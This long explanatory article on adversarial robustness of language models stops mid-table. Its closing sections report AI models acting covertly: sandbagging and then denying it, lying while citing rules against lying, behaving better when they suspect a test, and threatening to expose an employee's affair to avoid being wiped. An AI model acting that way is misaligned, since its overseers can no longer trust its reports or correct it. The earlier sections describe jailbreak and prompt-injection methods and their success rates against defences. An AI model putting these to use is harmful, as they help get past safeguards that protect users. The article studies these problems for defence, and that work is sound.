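Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change it in tiny steps along the gradient, the way they can with an image. They can only use the gradient to pick out replacements that might work, then test them. The best-known method of this kind, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), adds a short string to a harmful request and swaps the string's tokens one at a time, keeping the swaps that make a harmful answer more likely. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. By comparison, Mądry's team attacked each CIFAR-10 training image in seven steps.

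The space of possible attacks is far too large to cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and a prompt can be thousands of tokens long. The limit on pixel changes used for image attacks has no natural equivalent in text, because a request can be completely reworded and keep its meaning. Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so automatic searches are less reliable than they are for images. Programs that need little computing power break image defences far better than any person could, but expert human attackers still routinely beat automatic attacks on language models.

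Failures are also hard to recognise, as they were with the injury classifier. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that open-ended writing has a practically endless range of undesirable outputs, which makes it hard to define when an attack has succeeded. Researchers usually have another language model decide, and it makes mistakes. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) report in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that their judge counted a blog post as harmful although it argued that gambling addicts should never take out payday loans. Attackers trained by reward can also exploit the scoring. One attacker trained by Nasr's team learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Because of such exploits, the team checked all its successful attacks by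 hand.

### Five ways to train a model against attacks

In the simplest method, developers gather known attacks or write a program that generates them, pair each attack with the answer the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two defences against prompt injection, work roughly like this. The weakness is that the model may never be trained on an attack aimed at its latest version.

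R2D2, a method published in 2024 with a collection of harmful requests called HarmBench, puts the search inside the training loop, as PGD training does for images. It uses GCG to generate the attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, describe a similar loop, which they used on classifiers:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a pool.
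2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from ordinary data.
3. Train the model on them, save a copy, and return to the first step.

Because GCG is so slow, *continuous adversarial training* lets the attacker leave real text behind. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change by tiny amounts, like pixels. For a harmful request *x*, training solves

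$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\delta}\;\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x+\delta)\big].$$

Here δ is a change to the embeddings, and the two probabilities are for a particular harmful answer and a refusal. The attacker looks for the change that most favours the harmful answer. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to favour the refusal despite that change. The altered embeddings usually match no real words, so the method depends on the model's resistance carrying over to written attacks.

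*Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea further inside the network. The search changes the model's activations until the model gives a harmful answer, and training teaches the model to refuse despite the change. One change to the activations might represent many prompts that would have a similar effect.

*Circuit Breakers* targets the internal states that go with harmful answers. Developers record the model's activations on harmful text, then train it to produce very different activations on the same text, which disrupts the answer. The training also keeps the model's activations on harmless text much as they were. In principle, the method should work whichever prompt led to the harmful answer.

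### From 2% to 96%

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, three of which relied on training the model itself. Those three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, all failed almost completely.

Against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the team used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. In each session, the attacker generated an attempt, received the defended model's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 sessions for each target and used the scores to update the attacker. The attacker reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench and succeeded in every StruQ case.

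MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which tests software agents on office tasks and includes a fixed set of prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96% by replacing the fixed injections with an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote the most promising attempts and another scored the results from 1 to 10.

Fixed collections of jailbreaks are small, so a model trained on one can learn to recognise the examples without learning anything more general, and real attackers will write new ones. The researchers compare this to image classifiers, where only searching for attacks inside the training loop produced meaningful robustness. They found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break.

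Including an adversary in training does not guarantee a robust defence either. Data Sentinel is a detector trained against an opponent trying to get past it, and its developers reported that it missed almost nothing. Nasr's attacker got past it in every case and made the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy. The attacker's early attempts all failed, but midway through its training it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved rapidly. As in the Go experiment, stopping the attack early would have made the defence look much safer than it was.

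More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, people collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the automatic search. The comparison favours the people, because one success by any of several hundred competitors was enough. Even so, the automatic search missed failures in nearly a third of the cases, which is a problem for any developer who trains only on the failures a program finds.

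Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day, whereas breaking good encryption would take more computing than anyone has. Such results show that existing methods can still find working attacks, but not how much harder the training made the search or whether a casual attacker would succeed. For example, a defence could have made attacks take ten times as much computing and still have had a 96% attack success rate in these tests.

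### How a small search flatters a defence

Most developers test their defences with much less effort. Tamber and colleagues measured how much that effort matters, using models that score texts instead of writing them. One was a search model that ranks passages by relevance to a query. Failure is easy to define for this model, since an attack succeeds if an edited but still irrelevant passage ranks first.

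Researchers attacked a standard model and one trained to ignore simple edits, such as inserted or swapped letters. The smaller search kept the 8 best versions of a passage at each step, tried 8 variations of each, and stopped after 128 steps. The larger search kept 16 versions, tried 16 variations of each, and ran for up to 512 steps, so it could test 16 times as many versions.

| Model | Attack success, smaller search | Attack success, larger search |
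|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72% | 99.7% |
| Trained against these edits | 9% | 78% |

Training seems to prevent seven in eight of the successful attacks when the attacker uses the smaller search, but it prevents about one in five with the larger one. As with the injury classifier, training made the failures harder to find but left most of them in place. The average number of edits the attacker needed rose from 63 to 263, with failed attacks counted as 512.

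Training against one kind of attack also protected poorly against others. When Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, the standard search model scored the altered passage higher 31% of the time. Moderate training against letter and word edits barely changed this rate (30%). Training on inserted sentences reduced it to 10% but left the model as vulnerable to simple edits as before. Training on several kinds of attack together usually worked best and often slightly improved the models' ordinary performance.

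### Larger models and more rounds of training

The best evidence for steady progress comes from Howe and colleagues, who turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The attacker added ten tokens chosen by GCG to a text the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the classification changed.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model in one family and under 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model did worse than another that had less than a fiftieth as many parameters. Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of the loop described above cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought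 it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classification. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total.

These rates apply to attacks that add text at the end of the prompt, where the training attacks also put it. When the attacker inserted the text nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance, but some of the smaller ones stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. A person would see these as the same trick, so the models had learned something narrower than "ignore irrelevant text", much as KataGo learned particular rings.

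Howe and colleagues also compared how fast the two sides' costs grow. They calculated how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. For a given model size the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s<1.$$

If *s* were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its training compute to double the compute an attacker needs. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, an attacker could therefore keep up while increasing its compute more slowly than the defender. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that attacking a large enough model might take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters, and the disadvantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used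 in training.

### Training on a wider range of prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that earlier methods for chat models searched thoroughly for attacks close to each training prompt but used too few prompts. A model could withstand a string of optimised tokens and still comply if somebody put the same request in the past tense or translated it into another language.

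Their remedy, *Distributional Adversarial Training* (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and so can generate prompts that might have led to a given harmful answer. The team generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful request, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 most effective for each kind. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts.

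A theorem in the paper states what this could achieve in the ideal case:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{diffusion}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The two *R*s are the average worst-case losses on real prompts and on the generated ones, *M* is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the two sets of prompts differ. If *M* is 1 and ε is 0.05, the loss on real prompts is within 0.1 of the loss in training. It is hard to know ε for prompts that attackers have not yet written.

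Hu and colleagues tested the result on 100 other harmful requests with five methods: GCG, an attacker model that rewrites the request (PAIR), random alterations of its text (Best-of-N), plain repetition of the request, and prompts from the diffusion model. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. On Llama-3-8B, a small open chat model, GCG, the most famous automatic attack, broke between 3% and 9% of requests after earlier kinds of training. But the diffusion model's fluent, varied prompts broke 88% after continuous training, 92% after Circuit Breakers and 94% after latent adversarial training.

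With DAT, the five attack methods together succeeded on 36% of the requests on Llama and 18% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 77% and 75% with the best earlier training method. Part of this gain was to be expected, because the strongest attack in the test came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. But the variety of prompts also mattered, since increasing their number from one to 16 per kind of request cut the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. The search over embeddings was needed too, because without it random alterations still succeeded on 88% of requests.

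### Learning from the model's own refusals

Akhondzadeh and colleagues re-tested the published DAT models and found failure rates of 44% on Qwen and 47% on Llama, compared with 18% and 36% in the original test. Most of the other results agreed closely. The main difference was in the PAIR attack, which succeeded on none of the requests to Qwen in the original test but on 35% in the re-test. Both teams used the same named attack, so a residual failure rate can depend heavily on how well the attack is implemented.

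They also found that DAT had taught a very narrow response. In 100,000 answers to harmful requests, the Qwen model gave the same short refusal 99.66% of the time. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, direct refusals disappeared. The model mostly repeated itself endlessly or stopped, and occasionally complied. DAT makes one refusal more likely and particular harmful answers less likely, but does little to determine what the model does otherwise.

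*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (ASD) makes use of the fact that the model usually refuses a harmful request when nobody has disguised it. One copy of the model, the student, sees the disguised request and writes an answer. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the plain request and the student's answer so far. If the answer is harmful, training compares the two copies' probabilities for every next token and reduces

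$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where *p* is the student's probability for token *v* and *q* the teacher's. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 1%, the sum is about 3.8, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. Because the comparison continues through the whole answer, the student also learns how to turn back after a bad start. A second term compares the two copies on harmless requests, to keep the student's ordinary behaviour from drifting.

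The researchers repeated the attacks after each round of training. Of about 228,000 attempts on Qwen, 32,894 succeeded at first and 11 succeeded after four rounds. Those 11 successes were 0.005% of attempts, but they were spread over nine of the 100 kinds of request.

The next table gives their results on 100 requests not used in training. The attacks were the same five methods, with 250 steps of GCG, 20 attempts with PAIR, and about 1,000 attempts with each of the others. The last column shows how often the models answered harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

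| Model and training | Harmful requests broken | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added defence | 100% | 84% |
| DAT | 44% | 50% |
| ASD | 14% | 31% |
| DAT followed by ASD | 1% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, no added defence | 100% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 98% | 79% |
| Latent adversarial training | 96% | 53% |
| DAT | 47% | 42% |
| ASD | 8% | 44% |

ASD clearly removed many failures that these attacks could find. But some of the gain on Qwen came from refusing more of everything. Its refusals of harmless questions containing words with two meanings rose from 8% to 68%. A model can reach a very low attack success rate just by refusing. When ASD was run without the term for harmless requests, attacks on Llama succeeded for only 1% of harmful requests after one round, but the model answered none of the harmless lookalikes. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests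 hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. ASD's advantage over DAT is more convincing on Llama, where attacks succeeded less often against the ASD model and it answered slightly more harmless questions.

The residual rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Each comes from one training run. The 1% is one request out of 100, so the true rate could be nearly 5% even against the same attacks. The 8% for Llama comes from the best of several rounds, chosen by its score on the test requests themselves, and two later rounds scored 14% and 16%. Five of the 100 requests still succeeded against that model when the researchers repeated them undisguised up to 1,000 times.

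The attacks were also weaker than those that defeated Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran new searches on each finished model, but they used the same attack methods in training and testing. They designed none of these methods to exploit ASD. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues tested their models against human attackers or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The 1%, 8% and 14% are therefore best read as minimum failure rates for those models.

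## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in released models

Companies that sell language models publish some of their robustness tests in *system cards*, the reports that accompany a release. The newest models do much better than their predecessors on several of these tests, although persistent attackers still succeed on others. Released products also include filters, separate programs that inspect requests, documents and answers, so a low failure rate may come mostly from the filters rather than from the model's training.

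### Prompt injection in software agents

In a public competition in spring 2025, competitors tried to make 22 models, working as software agents, break the rules they had been given. Competitors could read each reply and adjust their next attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and over 60,000 successes, or about one in 30. When the researchers replayed a selection of the attacks on 19 models, nearly all models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

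The security company Gray Swan has since built a test from 1,804 attacks that people submitted to its later competitions. The attacks are fixed and were chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 6.5% for Fable 5, released in June, and 9.2% for the best model from another company. Most models from other companies were between 24% and 53%.

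Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, called Shade, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newest ones without adapting it to them. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on a more varied set of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column shows the results with a filter that checks what an agent reads for hidden instructions.

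| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of one attacker's attempts but only 9% of a stronger attacker's, with nothing else changed. Even with the filter, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of 40 against Fable 5.1.

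Anthropic considers this test harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker usually would not know the exact scenario and would risk detection by trying 200 times. That is a good reason not to treat 57% as a forecast, but the first column is no better, since outsiders can also improve their attacks.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much an attacker gains by responding to the model's answers, using leading language models as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time on the first try, and between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds to adjust. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not use them to recognize an attack.

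Attacks in that experiment succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but the two models had different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A developer who trains against a single automated attacker would probably miss many failures that other attackers can find.

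### Jailbreaks that work across a whole subject

The usual concern with dangerous knowledge is a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a subject. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The experts were attacking complete products, so better filters may explain much of the extra time.

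In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared how well four companies' products resisted jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, then tried 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 that experts had put together. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

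| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

By the rule of three, zero in 1,000 random attacks means that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal against those two models. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that repeatedly queries the model and adapts to its answers, so all 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result as "not a certificate of safety".

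Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. But the experts mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had found. Across the ten combinations of two models and five areas, the random and expert success rates ranked almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). A developer could therefore find many of these weaknesses with an inexpensive random search program, without waiting for skilled attackers.

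### The trend since early 2025

The next table lists the main results by date. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its system card.

| Date | System tested | Attack | Success rate | Effort or repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 models as agents | Competitors, adaptive | About 3% of attempts | Most rules broken within 10–100 attempts in replays |
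| 2025 | Two models released six months apart | UK government experts, adaptive | Both broken | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, coding | Up to 200 attempts | 0% | 0% after 200 attempts |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt | 78.6% by the 200th attempt |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's random combinations, fixed | 6.3% were universal | $58 to find one |
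| July 2026 | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI's random combinations, fixed | None universal | Over $14,000 to find one, if any exists |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, operating a computer screen | Shade, not retrained on this model | 0.07% of attempts | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger version of Shade | 56.9% of attempts | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |

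The clearest improvement is in resistance to attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attempts succeeded about one time in six in February and about one time in 1,400 in September. The two models belong to different product lines and the tests may have differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. In coding, the attack success rate appears to have risen from 0% to 57%. The September attacker was much stronger, so the rise does not show that the newer model is worse, but it does suggest that February's 0% was partly due to a weak attack.

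There is less evidence on expert time. An increase from ten minutes to seven hours is a real obstacle to a casual attacker, but a determined group can easily spend a day on an attack, and the technique can then spread to people who could not have found it.

### Retraining on newly discovered attacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both retrain their models on prompt injections found by automated attackers. As described earlier, this retraining completely stopped one kind of new attack on Gemini but left it almost as vulnerable as before to another. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's new attempts. Neither company promises to stop every prompt injection.

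Sometimes the developer updates a filter instead of the model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new filter blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure shows that the repair worked on the reported technique, but it doesn't measure how many other techniques still work.

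Fixing jailbreaks in one area may also leave other areas vulnerable. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found at least as many as before. Grok's developer may have changed the model's training, its filters or both, so these results are evidence that the repair was uneven, but not evidence of what adversarial training did.

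### What filters add

Anthropic's best-known filters are its *constitutional classifiers*. One checks what the user writes and another checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested them on about 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model without the filters and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

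People attacked an earlier, stricter prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, a later version was tested publicly for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total and could adapt their attacks to the filters. Four of them got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

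The effect of a filter on the answers users receive can be written as

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{model complies})\times\Pr(\text{filter misses it}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

With the filters on, the artificial jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time instead of 86%, so the filters missed about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The model itself was as likely to comply as before, because an outside filter only reduces how many attacks get through. Retraining can make the model less likely to comply.

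The second term depends heavily on the model. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, adding the filter against hidden instructions cut the attack success rate to about a fifth of its previous level for Opus 5, but only to about four fifths for Sonnet 5. Without the filter, Sonnet was the hardest model to attack, and the attacks that still worked on it were apparently also hard for the filter to detect. If that pattern is common, a developer cannot estimate the safety of a combined system by multiplying two failure rates measured separately.

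Anthropic relies on filters to make its public models safer in subjects such as biology and hacking. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users, but Fable has additional filters for these subjects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November.

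The model's own refusals are less reliable. Without the extra production filters, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of harmful computer tasks, even though none were disguised with a jailbreak. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and 93.8%, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model was at least about as good as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to prompt injection and refusal of harmful requests evidently do not improve together.

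Filters designed to stop users from misusing a model can also create failures, by passing requests to another model that is easier for third parties to hijack. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and attacks succeeded on roughly nine in ten of those. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

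The zero for Fable 5.1 is encouraging, but it may overstate the model's robustness. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the hacking filter let through, and the ones the filter sent to the older model may have contained the more dangerous attacks. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the filter switched off.

The fallback also inconveniences ordinary users. When Anthropic released the first version of Fable, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned almost the same safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Empty responses prevent harm, but testers can't tell from them what the model would have done.

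Judging adversarial training requires knowing which part of a product stops an attack, because a filter can make the product safer while the model keeps the same tendency to fail. Failures can reappear when a request gets past the filter, the developer offers the model without it, or the model causes a kind of harm that the filter does not recognise.

### Problems with the published figures

Changes in testing can affect a measured attack success rate more than changes in the model do. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the June system card for Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for coding attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's September card gives 9.70% for the same model and number of attempts. The September figure includes answers from the older fallback model, which produced nearly all the responses in that test. Gray Swan had also discovered that some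 earlier runs used the wrong reasoning settings. Neither figure is false, but comparing them would wrongly suggest that Fable 5 had become over 20 times easier to attack.

Comparisons between companies have similar problems. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their prompt injection filters, whereas other companies' public products may have included such filters. Anthropic also leaves out models that people attacked in the competitions behind the benchmark. This is reasonable because attacks tend to work best on the model they were written for, but it removes some of the older models needed to show a trend.

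PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These results are useful evidence that failures remain, but PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Developers have a reason to play failures down, and they choose which of their own results to publish.

People can disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. In June 2026, a researcher said that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A tester who counts any forbidden answer will record more failures than one who counts only answers that would help someone cause serious harm.

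The largest gap in public information concerns training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among the details that Anthropic has not disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much adversarial training either model received or which attacks that training included. Outsiders also cannot compare a released model with an otherwise identical one trained without adversarial examples, a comparison Redwood made for its injury classifier. OpenAI has described its training against GPT-Red in some detail, but GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that training.

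## Training against deception and other misbehaviour by the model itself

Jailbreaks and prompt injections require an attacker, but a model can also misbehave without one, for example by claiming to have finished work it has not done or by sabotaging a rival system to reach a goal. Attempts to train out such misbehaviour are the closest available evidence on learned goals, because the failure starts with what the model is trying to achieve.

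Developers usually build situations in advance that tempt the model to misbehave, then train it on good responses to them. Most of this work is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because developers don't repeatedly search for new failures. Of the main studies below, only the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments included strict adversarial training. The others tested related kinds of safety training.

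### Training models not to act covertly

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The teams studied *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They used these as a simple stand-in for *scheming*, in which a model hides that it is pursuing its own agenda.

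In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes how OpenAI's o3 model had to grade a record of its own earlier work, in which it had deliberately underperformed. The model recognised this immediately, reasoned that nobody was monitoring its thoughts, and reported that it had not underperformed on purpose.

The training began with a short specification whose main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers showed the model this text, had it work through training tasks, and kept the runs in which it behaved honestly and reasoned about the rules. They then trained it to reproduce those runs without seeing the specification. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only the model's actions, because rewarding its reasoning might have taught it to write whatever scored well.

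The model could complete the main training tasks only by secretly breaking a rule. To give an invented example, it might have to report sales figures that appear only in a file it is not allowed to open. The right response was to decline and explain the conflict. Since a model could earn full reward on these tasks by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical ones that could be completed honestly. In the sales example, the figures would also appear in a permitted file.

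The test included sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreported facts as well as secret rule-breaking. Other researchers independently built its 26 evaluations, which had over 180 environments and were quite unlike the training tasks. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

The researchers read the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only those where the model clearly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the figures, which would leave the thirtyfold ratio about the same.

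OpenAI describes the remaining failures as rare but serious. In some, the model never mentioned the specification. In others, it cited the rule against lying and then lied, and very occasionally it invented a rule requiring it to lie. At a rate of 0.4%, a model would have about a one in three chance of acting covertly at least once in 100 such situations, assuming the cases were independent.

Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations that resembled real use, in which a model might falsely claim to have improved a user's code. OpenAI does not fully understand why this reduction was smaller. It measured deception differently in these conversations, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

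The reduction in covert actions mostly lasted through further training. The researchers took a model that had learned to avoid covert actions and gave it more reinforcement learning on coding, using over 100 times as much computing as the training against covert actions. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate before it was trained to avoid them. But it cited the specification less often, and in some runs it reasoned that finishing the task mattered more than being open.

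### How much of the improvement is test awareness?

A model would get the same scores whether it had learned not to deceive or had learned to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. In about 2% of runs before the training, o3 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. After the training, both models did so in about 5% of runs.

To check whether the model's remarks about testing affected its behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning and let it continue. In Hobbhahn's figures, removing the remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Inserting them into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. The model therefore behaved somewhat better when it thought it was being tested.

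Stated awareness of being tested can explain only part of the improvement. Even if every run in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, that would explain only about 5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its rate of covert actions fell. Unstated awareness could account for more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, although they never mentioned being in a test.

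Newer models recognise tests more often, and safety training is not the main cause. In one OpenAI model that had received no safety training, a long run of reinforcement learning for capability raised stated awareness of being tested from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Apollo's tests in 54% of cases on the strictest count and 80% on a looser one, and Hobbhahn no longer trusted the model's scores.

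Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey tried to get round this by partly suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of existing tests normally and in roughly 8% with this activity suppressed. Changing a model's internal activity may disturb other behaviour too, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. But the increase does show that the 0% result depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

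The covert-action study also relied on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers repeating the study on these models would probably find it harder to tell intentional deception from a mistake.

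### Training on examples and training on reasons

Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. The models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave the models a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training this behaviour out. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced responses using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced the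 rate to about 3%.

They then tried training data much less like the test. The user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get round oversight for a reasonable purpose. The assistant only gave advice, without taking actions or using tools. Claude drafted each problem and answer, then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

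| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
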